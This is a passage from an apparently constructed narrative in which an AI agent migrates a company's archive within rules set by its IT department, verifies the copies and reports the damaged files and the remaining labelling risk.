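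Looking for hazards takes two telephone calls. The legal department says a court has ordered the company to leave five contracts where they are. Copying them would not satisfy the order if the old provider then deleted the originals, so a lawyer gets the provider's written agreement to preserve those five files. The accounts department says its payment system reads invoices from the old address, so the department postpones Monday's payments until somebody has changed the address.

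At 4 p.m., the head of IT emails the staff, including the auditor, to say that an outside firm will hold encrypted copies of some archive files and that the firm's store does not count as internal. The agent then starts copying to the firm the files whose labels show that they are not payroll records. It copies the unlabelled scans to the company's own stores, which have enough room and which its old rule already allows.

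By 9 p.m. the agent has finished. It lists the archive again, compares the copies with the originals and reports two damaged files, which it copies again. Some risk remains, because nobody has opened the labelled files to check the labels. If a payslip was labelled "invoice", the provider now has it, although only in encrypted form.

The agent's permission to upload expires at 6 p.m. on Monday, but the copies stay. The old provider has deleted nearly all the originals, so deleting the copies when the permission expired would have destroyed most of the archive. The IT department can now write a permanent rule for outside stores and check it properly. It also removes the old provider's space from the list of internal stores, where it had been for years without an end date.
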